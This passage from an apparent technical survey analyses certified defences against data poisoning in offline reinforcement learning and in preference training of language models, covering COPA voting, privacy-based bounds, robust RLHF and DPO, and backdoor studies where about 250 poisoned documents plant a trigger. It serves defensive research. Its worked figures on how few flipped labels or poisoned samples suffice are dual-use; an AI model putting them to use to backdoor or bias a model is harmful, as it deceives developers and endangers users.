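Certificates for single states do not guarantee a whole episode, because once one action changes, the policy reaches states that the original run never visited. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) make the same point about generated text in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, where a certificate for one word fails if an attacker can change an earlier word.

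COPA therefore searches through every course that the episode could take. For each state it works out which actions could win after K changes. K turned policies can give action a at most $n_a + K$ votes, and every rival with too many votes has to lose the excess. Action a is possible if

$$\sum_{a'} \max\big(n_{a'} - n_a - K + \mathbf{1}[a' \text{ wins ties}],\,0\big) \le K.$$

In the pedestrian example, continuing becomes possible with six changes. Accelerating becomes possible only with 16 if it loses ties, because the attacker has to pull down both leading actions.

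The search starts at K = 0 with the single trajectory that the policy follows if the log is untampered. It then raises K to the next value at which some new action becomes possible, follows each new branch to its end, and records the lowest return found. The search requires a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, and the number of branches can grow exponentially. Wu and colleagues stopped after 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout. Liu and colleagues report that full episodes have about 2,000 and 600 steps, respectively.

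With a fixed window, finding the exact set of possible actions is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Wu and colleagues prove this from the set cover problem, which asks whether a limited number of sets from a collection can together contain every element. They turn each set into a policy and each element into a rival action, and each policy votes for the elements of its set at different steps. They set the vote totals so that the attacker's action can at best tie with a rival unless the attacker also takes a vote from that rival. To win, the attacker must therefore change policies that together cover all the elements. COPA instead computes a larger set that includes every possible action, which keeps the bound valid but makes it looser.

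Wu and colleagues see this hardness as evidence that the temporal vote resists targeted attacks, but the evidence is weak. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and the cases in the proof have far more actions than the three in Freeway or the four in Breakout.

### What COPA certified

The table gives results for 50 policies trained with DQN, a standard method that learns action values with a neural network. Highway is a simulated driving task.

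| Task | Return of one ordinary policy | Return, vote on current state | Return, vote over four states | Mean changes tolerated, current state | Mean changes tolerated, four states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 17.2 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 |

Voting over four states cost three quarters of the return in Breakout and more than half in Highway, and it did not even improve the average certificate there. (The ordinary policy's return in Breakout varied so much between runs that its lead over the simple vote is uncertain.)

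Even a unanimous vote of 50 policies tolerates at most 25 changes. The Freeway dataset has 121,892 trajectories and the Breakout dataset has 209,049, so the best possible certificate covers about 0.02% of Freeway and 0.01% of Breakout.

### Thin partitions

More partitions would raise this ceiling but leave each policy less data to learn from. Suppose 50 policies split the two-action log, each record counts as a one-step trajectory, and every policy gets 196 records of the common action and four of the rare one. If each policy takes the action with the higher average, about nine choose the rare action by chance. The vote is then 41 to 9 for the common action and tolerates 15 or 16 changes, depending on which action wins ties.

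This certificate is almost exact. About 17 of the policies have two successes and two failures for the rare action. Deleting one failure raises the action's average to 0.67, which is enough to change that policy's vote, so 17 deletions change the decision. A single learner that averages the whole log would withstand 66 deletions. The vote has a guarantee that the single learner lacks, but an attacker can defeat it with about a quarter as many deletions.

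With pessimistic policies, four successes in four records give the rare action a lower bound of only 0.32, against about 0.50 for the common action, so the vote is unanimous and the certificate is 24 or 25 changes. An attacker would actually need well over a hundred, because each policy now switches only if its records contain about eight successes and no failures for the rare action. The certificate is lower because it doesn't account for how the policies learn. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses such knowledge to tighten certificates for classifiers, with the largest gains when there are few partitions. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds the effect of poisoning on training itself, though its certificates may be incomplete, meaning they can miss real robustness.

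The pessimistic vote can also reduce reward when the data are clean. If the rare action has a true mean reward of 0.9, a pessimistic learner trained on the whole clean log takes it, but no policy trained on only four records can. The vote then earns 0.3 less per decision than that learner.

A longer log does not remove this conflict if the attacker's share stays the same. To withstand an attacker who replaces a share ε of N trajectories, COPA needs at least 4εN partitions, even if every vote is unanimous. Each policy then gets at most 1/(4ε) trajectories on average, which is 25 when ε is 1%.

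How well a learner performs with so little data depends on the task. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if accurate prediction takes n clean examples, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If this is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is optimal up to a constant factor.

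In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) give a similar rule of thumb for how many classifiers a dataset can support without losing accuracy. They also found that training 16 narrower networks was faster than training one large network (2.9 hours versus 5.3), but classifying 50,000 images was slower (119 seconds versus 15). For COPA with a flexible window, one Freeway episode took 79 seconds, compared with 2.5 for a single policy.

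### Noise instead of partitions

Liu and colleagues limit the influence of false data by capping the size of each training update to the network's weights and then adding Gaussian noise to it. This is a standard way to achieve differential privacy, which keeps a trained system from revealing much about any one person's record and also limits the effect of a false record.

Let M(D) be the policy that this random process learns from the log D. For every log $\tilde D$ within r changes of D, and every set S of policies, the training satisfies

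$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\rho}\,\Pr[M(\tilde D)\in S] + \delta.$$

The privacy parameter ρ covers all r changes together, and δ is a small allowance for rare failures. (The privacy literature usually writes ε for ρ.) Suppose that returns lie between 0 and $J_{\max}$. The expected return is the integral, over t from 0 to $J_{\max}$, of the probability that the return exceeds t. Applying the inequality at every t and rearranging gives

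$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge e^{-\rho}\big(J(\pi) - J_{\max}\,\delta\big),$$

where J(π) is the expected return after clean training and $J(\tilde\pi)$ the expected return after poisoned training. With ρ = 0.5 and a negligible δ, poisoned training keeps at least $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%, of the clean return. To guarantee half, ρ can be at most 0.69. If δ is exactly 0, the parameter for r changes is r times the parameter for one, so a guarantee against 70 changes leaves only about 0.01 for each.

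The bound holds for random environments and continuous actions, neither of which COPA's search can handle. But it applies to the average over all possible draws of the training noise, so a single unlucky training run can fall below it.

Most of Liu and colleagues' results use Rényi differential privacy, a variant that tracks privacy loss over many training steps more tightly. At the same noise level in Freeway, it raised the mean number of changed trajectories that a DQN action was certified to withstand from 0.7 to 58.7.

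These certificates for single actions use the votes of 50 policies, each trained on the log with its own noise. The votes are only a sample of what random training might produce, so a split of 30 to 18 is too close to certify anything at the 99.9% confidence Liu and colleagues use. COPA tolerates five changes with the same split.

The table shows what the noise costs in clean return and what it gains, for DQN and changes to whole trajectories:

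| Game | Training | Clean return | Mean changes tolerated | Largest number tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No noise | 20.1 | none certified | none certified |
| Freeway | Noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 | 66 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 13 |
| Breakout | No noise | 385.4 | none certified | none certified |
| Breakout | Noise level 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 | 98 |
| Breakout | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 | 99 |
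| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | 25 |

Liu and colleagues say their certificates are about five times larger than COPA's. That is roughly true in Freeway, for both the largest value and the mean. In Breakout, the largest value is about four times COPA's, but the mean is only 15% higher at a similar clean return. At the lowest noise level, the mean is less than half of COPA's.

They also attacked their own HalfCheetah policies, whose clean return was 87.0. Negating the rewards in 10% of the trajectories lowered the return to 68.5, compared with a certified minimum of 48.8. Negating them in 20% lowered it to 61.0, compared with a certified minimum of 23.2. These gaps may reflect a loose bound, a weak attack or both, since negating rewards is far from the worst an attacker could do.

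### What the 7% counts

The paper's headline result is that return falls by no more than 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, against 0.008% for COPA. Both percentages count trajectories, but apparently in logs of very different length. Liu and colleagues' Freeway log has only 976 trajectories, and 0.008% of that would be less than a tenth of one trajectory. The figure fits Wu and colleagues' log instead:

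| Game | Liu and colleagues | COPA |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 7.17% of 976, about 70 trajectories | 0.008% of 121,892, about 10 trajectories |
| Breakout | 2.05% of 3,648, about 75 trajectories | 0.0075% of 209,049, about 16 trajectories |

Measured in trajectories, the improvement in Freeway is about sevenfold, although the percentages differ by a factor of 900. The two methods also certify different things, because COPA's figure is for one run of 400 steps and counts a replaced trajectory twice. A longer log would probably help the noisy method because each trajectory would enter training less often. It would not raise COPA's ceiling, which depends only on the number of policies.

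The 7% figure does not apply to an attacker who picks individual transitions. Liu and colleagues report that, for the same guaranteed return, an attacker can change about ten times as many transitions as trajectories. For 70 trajectories, that is about 700 transitions, or 0.035% of the two million in the log.

### Measuring return, and logs that are already poisoned

Both certificates for return need a clean environment. COPA's search must try every branch in it. Liu and colleagues play each of their 50 policies ten times and compute a lower confidence limit for J(π) from the 500 results. At 99.9% confidence, their formula puts the limit $0.087\,J_{\max}$ below the average. The formula assumes that all 500 results are independent, but the ten results from each policy depend on the same training run. Counting only 50 independent results would widen the margin to $0.28\,J_{\max}$, which is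 often too wide to be useful.

A hospital cannot run such tests, and someone who can run them needs the certificate less. If the log is already poisoned, the 500 plays measure the return of the poisoned policies directly. The theorem then adds only an upper limit on the return that clean training would have achieved, about 1.65 times the poisoned return when ρ is 0.5. The theorem is mainly useful for forecasting from a clean log, where it bounds the damage if someone tampers with a later copy.

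COPA can certify a single action without an environment, using only a state to vote on. Ghitu and Wicker note that partition voting does not assume clean training data, because the guarantee works in both directions. If the vote on a poisoned log tolerates K changes and the attacker made at most K, the clean log is within K changes of it, and training on the clean log would have led to the same action.

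The user still has to know that the attacker stayed within K. Suppose the clean vote was 30 to 18 for braking, and the attacker switched 20 of the braking policies to continuing. The vote is now 38 to 10 for continuing, with a certificate of 13 or 14 changes. The certificate is correct, since the clean log is 20 changes away, but the certified action is wrong. To get a certificate of K for a wrong action, an attacker has to make more than K changes, so if the certificate is large, any successful attack must have been large too.

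### Targeted attacks and triggers

A guarantee of 61% of the clean return allows an attacker to cause the 39% loss in any state, including the one where the car meets a pedestrian. A certificate that the car brakes in that state holds whatever the attacker's goal and however rarely the state occurs. Certifying actions in this way would also cover an attack by a seller who wants a recommendation system to favour its products without lowering the return.

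The rule for possible actions also gives the number of changes needed to produce a particular action. In the example, making the car accelerate takes 16 changes, although six are enough to stop it from braking. Ghitu and Wicker present their method as the first to certify against such targeted attacks, but COPA's rule already did this for a single vote.

Triggers are harder to cover. The user can compute the vote on any image from the camera, so nobody has to know the trigger in advance. If the attacker poisoned no more than the certified number of trajectories, clean training would have led to the same action on that image. This protects the user only if clean training handles the image well. Wang and Feizi accordingly state that aggregation defences protect against backdoors on the assumption that the trigger would fail without poisoned data.

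The certified number may also be far too small. In the example of the car and the sticker, the attacker's 100 invented records would average about two in each of 50 partitions, and every policy might learn to leave the lane. The vote would then be unanimous, and the certificate would correctly cover 24 or 25 changes, but the attacker made at least 100. If one record is enough to teach a policy the trigger, the attacker could win the vote with 26 records, one in each of 26 partitions, which is 0.26% of the log. BAFFLE altered 10% of the records in each log. That many changes, spread at random, would reach almost every long trajectory, and no certificate that counts trajectories covers an attack on nearly all of them.

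## Corrupted preference data and language models

Most of the logs discussed so far contain rewards. Developers of language models usually don't have rewards, so they show people two answers to the same prompt and record which answer each person prefers. A model trained on a fixed log of these comparisons is an offline learner. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and an episode usually lasts one step.

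### From comparisons to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first turns the comparisons into a reward function r. It usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

$$\Pr(a \succ b \mid s)=\sigma\big(r(s,a)-r(s,b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The learner picks the reward function that makes the recorded preferences most likely, then looks for a policy with a high reward. Only differences in reward matter, since adding 5 to every answer's reward doesn't change the preference probabilities.

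A pessimistic learner keeps a confidence set Θ of all reward functions that fit the log nearly as well as the best one. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, use the rule

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\Theta}\ \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]\big),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy, such as the model before preference training. The reference policy scores 0 under every reward function, so the learner moves away from it only if every function in the set favours the change.

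Suppose a log has 10,000 comparisons. In 200 of them, the prompt describes a worrying symptom, and one answer advises seeing a doctor while the other recommends a supplement. People preferred the doctor answer 160 times, which gives it a reward lead of log(160/40) = 1.39. The supplement's maker then flips 100 of those 160 labels, which is 1% of the log but half of the labels for this prompt. The doctor answer now has 60 votes and the supplement answer has 140, so the estimated lead is −0.85, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to −0.54. The true lead is far outside this interval, and the pessimistic learner switches to the supplement.

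### A robust version of RLHF

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, combined offline RLHF with guarantees against corruption. Their log contains N pairs of trajectories from a linear MDP, with one label per pair. The attacker reads the log and may alter a fraction ε of the pairs, including the trajectories. They call this Huber contamination, but it is strong contamination.

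The algorithm has three main steps:

1. Fit a linear reward function by trimmed maximum likelihood, which uses the (1 − ε)N comparisons that fit best together and ignores the rest.
2. Keep every reward function whose average log-likelihood is within a margin of the fitted one. The margin is $6\varepsilon H\sqrt d$ for corruption plus $2(d/N)\log(HN/\delta)$ for chance.
3. Search this set for the most pessimistic reward function, running a robust offline algorithm such as R-LSVI on each candidate.

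Under uniform coverage, the fitted reward function is accurate enough that the learner can skip the confidence set and run R-LSVI once.

Trimming can make matters worse in the supplement example. If the other 9,800 labels split 60 to 40, the best-fitting 99% of the log leaves out the 60 remaining votes for the doctor, which are all genuine but are now the minority.

The wider confidence set corrects the mistake. The true reward function's average log-likelihood is at most about 0.012 below that of the fitted one, because the attacked prompt makes up only 2% of the log. With d = 2 and 95% confidence, the margin for chance is 0.005, which would exclude the true function. The margin for corruption adds 0.085, which is enough to include it. The set then contains functions that favour either answer, so the learner keeps the reference policy's behaviour. That behaviour is safe here only if the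 model already tended to recommend the doctor.

The corruption term in the guarantee depends on coverage, here measured on differences between the two trajectories in a pair as well as on the trajectories themselves:

| Coverage | Corruption term, leaving out constants |
|---|---|
| Uniform, with ξ at least 5ε | $(H^3+\sqrt{Hd})\,\varepsilon^{1-o(1)}/\xi$ |
| Relative condition number κ | $H^2d\sqrt{\kappa\varepsilon}+H^{5/4}d^{3/4}(\kappa\varepsilon)^{1/4}$ |
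| Relative condition number κ and generalised coverage ratio ν | $\nu H^2d^{3/2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ |

The first bound is weaker than it looks. The expression $\varepsilon^{1-o(1)}$ stands for ε times $e^{\sqrt{\log(1/2\delta\varepsilon)}}$, which is about 0.14 when ε is 1% and δ is 5%, larger than $\sqrt\varepsilon = 0.1$. The full theorem also multiplies this quantity by $e^{2L}$, where L is the largest length of a trajectory's feature vector.

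In the second row, reducing ε from 1% to 0.01% shrinks the larger term only to about a third of its size. R-LSVI returns a policy and its estimated value, but not the direction in which to adjust the reward function, so the algorithm estimates that direction from differences between inexact values. This turns an error of size $f$ into one of order $\sqrt f$. For the third row, Mandal and colleagues replace R-LSVI with a method that also returns the direction.

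The second version needs on the order of $H^{3/2}d^5/\varepsilon^3$ runs of R-LSVI. With one step ($H = 1$), ten features ($d = 10$) and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, that is $10^{11}$ runs, ignoring constants. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave language models to future work.

### Strong preferences are easier to distort

Zhou and colleagues found that an earlier version of the uniform-coverage theorem lacked an exponential factor because one inequality in its proof was reversed. The July 2026 version includes the factor, which arises because σ is almost flat when one answer is much better than the other. If false labels move the observed share of people preferring one answer from 50% to 51%, the estimated reward difference changes by 0.04, whereas a move from 99% to 98% changes it by 0.70.

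Zhou and colleagues' bounds contain the factor $1/\gamma = 2+e^{B}+e^{-B}$, where B limits the size of the reward weights; the factor is about 150 when B is 5. For one-step problems in which the attacker changes only labels, the bound for their pessimistic learner has a corruption term of order $\sqrt{d\kappa\varepsilon}/\gamma$, or $\varepsilon/(\gamma\xi)$ under uniform coverage. More data does not reduce either term. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the dependence on ε/ξ is the best possible.

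Their estimator for this setting is ordinary logistic regression with no trimming. Protection against a targeted attack therefore has to come from the allowance for uncertainty, here the width of the confidence set, as it does for R-LSVI on bounded rewards.

Privacy measures can amplify the attack. Some systems flip each label at random with a known probability, so that nobody can be sure what a person chose. The learner must then scale up the labels to correct for the flips. If the attacker acts after the flips, the learner scales up the false labels too. With a flip probability of 27%, this multiplies the corruption term by about 2.2.

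### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons. For a preferred answer $a_w$ and a rejected answer $a_l$, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_w\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_l\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_l\mid s)}\Big),$$

summed over the log. A small β lets the policy move far from the reference.

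In the supplement example, the exact solution multiplies the odds of recommending the supplement by $(140/60)^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model recommends it 1% of the time, the trained model recommends it 2.3% of the time when β = 1 and 98% of the time when β = 0.1, the value Zhou and colleagues use in their experiments. Training often stops before it reaches the exact solution, so the real change may be smaller.

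DPO has no confidence set and therefore no pessimism. Zhou and colleagues' bound for DPO depends on the largest coverage coefficient over all policies in the class, while the bound for pessimistic RLHF depends only on the coefficient for the comparison policy. They cite a proof that standard DPO cannot avoid this dependence. *SquareχPO* (2025) gives a direct method for Huber contamination of the labels that also covers non-linear models.

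*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) defends DPO against an attacker who may flip any K labels. In a log-linear policy, the counterpart of a linear reward, flipping a label changes that comparison's gradient by β times the feature difference between the two answers, whatever the current weights are. The defender can therefore calculate before training how much harm each flip could do. The Trim-K method removes the K comparisons with the largest possible effect, without trying to identify false labels, and a softer version gives them less weight instead. An attacker who can only flip labels cannot influence which comparisons the defender removes.

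The trained weights provably differ from those of DPO on clean data by at most an amount of order K/N divided by the curvature of the loss. This guarantee fails if the defender sets K too low, while setting it too high discards more genuine data than necessary.

Trim-K removes comparisons with large feature differences, regardless of how rare their prompts are. If all feature differences in the supplement example have length 1, it removes 100 comparisons arbitrarily. Rarity affects the bound through the curvature, which is at most 0.02/4 when β = 1. The resulting bound on the change in the reward difference is at least 6, while the attack changed it by 2.2.

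Yang and colleagues tested the method on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. They measured the KL divergence between the trained policy and DPO on clean data, where lower is better. When the attack flipped the comparisons with the largest possible effect, which are exactly the ones the defence removes, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. Against the targeted attack from *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), the best version reached 0.118, compared with 0.130 for DPO with the same regularisation and no trimming. With fewer flips, discarding data could do more harm than the attack.

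### The cost of forcing a chosen policy

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study how many comparisons an attacker must add to make the learner adopt a particular policy. They assume the attacker knows the learner and can write pairs of answers with any feature difference. For both RLHF and DPO, their upper bounds on the number needed grow in proportion to the number of clean comparisons.

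When clean comparisons contradict the attacker, the number of false comparisons needed naturally grows with the size of the dataset, since each false comparison can outweigh only a limited number of genuine ones. In the clean supplement log, 121 added votes turn a result of 160 to 40 into 160 to 161. In a log ten times as long, the attacker needs 1,201 votes, which is roughly the same fraction.

When there are no clean comparisons, an RLHF learner with regularisation constant λ adopts the reward weights $\omega^\dagger$ after about

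$$\frac{\lambda\,\|\omega^\dagger\|^2}{0.278}$$

false comparisons. The same calculation applies if a large clean log exists but contains nothing about the feature that the attacker uses, such as a trigger phrase. The loss then splits into two independent parts, one for the trigger and one for everything else. With λ = 1 and a target weight of 3 on the trigger, 33 comparisons are enough, whether the log has a thousand clean comparisons or a billion. (If λ grows with the log, so does the number.)

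Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes harder to manipulate than RLHF as the target policy moves further from the reference policy. They base this on a lower bound for DPO that subtracts the number of clean comparisons. When the dataset is large enough, the bound becomes negative and no longer supports the conclusion.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported a similar pattern in language models. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers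 added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase preceded random text, to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger but behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the 250 documents' share of the training tokens fell from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoors also appeared at similar points in training.

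Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required.

These experiments used supervised learning, mostly pretraining, rather than offline reinforcement learning, so the models learned to predict text without any rewards. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it persists through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that made the model switch languages, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

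### What a constant count means for a bound in ε

If an attacker always supplies 250 false comparisons, the corruption fraction shrinks as the log grows:

| Comparisons in the log | ε | √ε |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 0.016 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00025% | 0.0016 |

If the number of false records stays fixed as the dataset size $N$ grows, a corruption term linear in ε falls faster than the sampling error, which is of order $\sqrt{d/N}$, and a term in √ε falls at the same rate. In theory, the harm eventually becomes negligible in both cases, yet 250 documents compromised a model trained on 260 billion tokens.

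One result bounds average loss, which still allows a backdoor, as the sticker example showed. For the other, Souly and colleagues measured how the poisoned models behaved after the trigger, and without the trigger those models behaved normally.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models predicted clean text after a fraction ε of their pretraining text was corrupted. The damage approximately followed a power law in ε, with an exponent that depended on model size and training time. Performance on clean text thus depends on the fraction of poisoned data, while the success of a trigger in Souly and colleagues' experiments depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples.

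Coverage also differs. Adding any number of clean records without the trigger does not dilute the poison among the records that contain it. The 33 comparisons in the earlier calculation are the linear version of this case.

The theorems also assume a learner with known features and an exact or nearly exact fit, while a language model learns its own features through many small updates. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attack needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to succeed, because attacks needed more poisoned samples when each batch contained many of them. Deep models often have more features than records, and Tran and colleagues found the standard bounds vacuous in that case.

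Souly and colleagues' models had no defence against poisoning, but that alone does not explain the difference, because Zhou and colleagues' guarantee covers ordinary logistic regression. Trimming might have helped against gibberish, which would stand out because it is hard to predict, but it would be less likely to remove a fluent, harmful answer.

Whether ε or the number of corrupted labels stays constant depends on how the attacker gains access. An attacker who controls 1% of a company's labellers supplies 1% of the labels however many the company collects, but one with 20 fake accounts supplies a shrinking share as the number of users grows.

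### Poisoning experiments on preference data

Experiments show that language models easily learn false preferences from corrupted data but do not always generate the answers they learn to prefer. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons used for DPO favoured answers with a negative stance towards AI. A Pythia model preferred the attacker's answer in 6.5% of those pairs before training and 98.7% afterwards. For a Qwen model, the share rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. On new prompts, however, the models produced such answers much less often. This is probably because DPO trains a model to rank one answer above another, which does not require either answer to become probable.

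*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) poisoned 200 of 2,000 comparisons through ordinary user feedback to make a model repeat false information. Under DPO, the effect was 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended answers. General ability did not change significantly, so a company that tested only that would have missed the effect.

Training on clean preference data can remove a backdoor planted at an earlier stage, but not reliably. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning examples made a trigger work more than 90% of the time. After DPO on clean comparisons, a reward model's scores for answers with and without the trigger overlapped. However, Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which a gibberish backdoor survived both fine-tuning and DPO.

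None of these experiments shows whether the number of poisoned comparisons or their fraction matters for preference data. Souly and colleagues noted in 2025 that earlier studies of poisoning after pretraining, including those on human feedback, had not varied the mix of clean and poisoned data. A direct test would keep 200 poisoned comparisons fixed while increasing the clean ones from 2,000 to 200,000. Under the linear analysis, the attack should keep working if it uses a trigger absent from the clean data, and weaken if it targets prompts that the added clean comparisons also cover.
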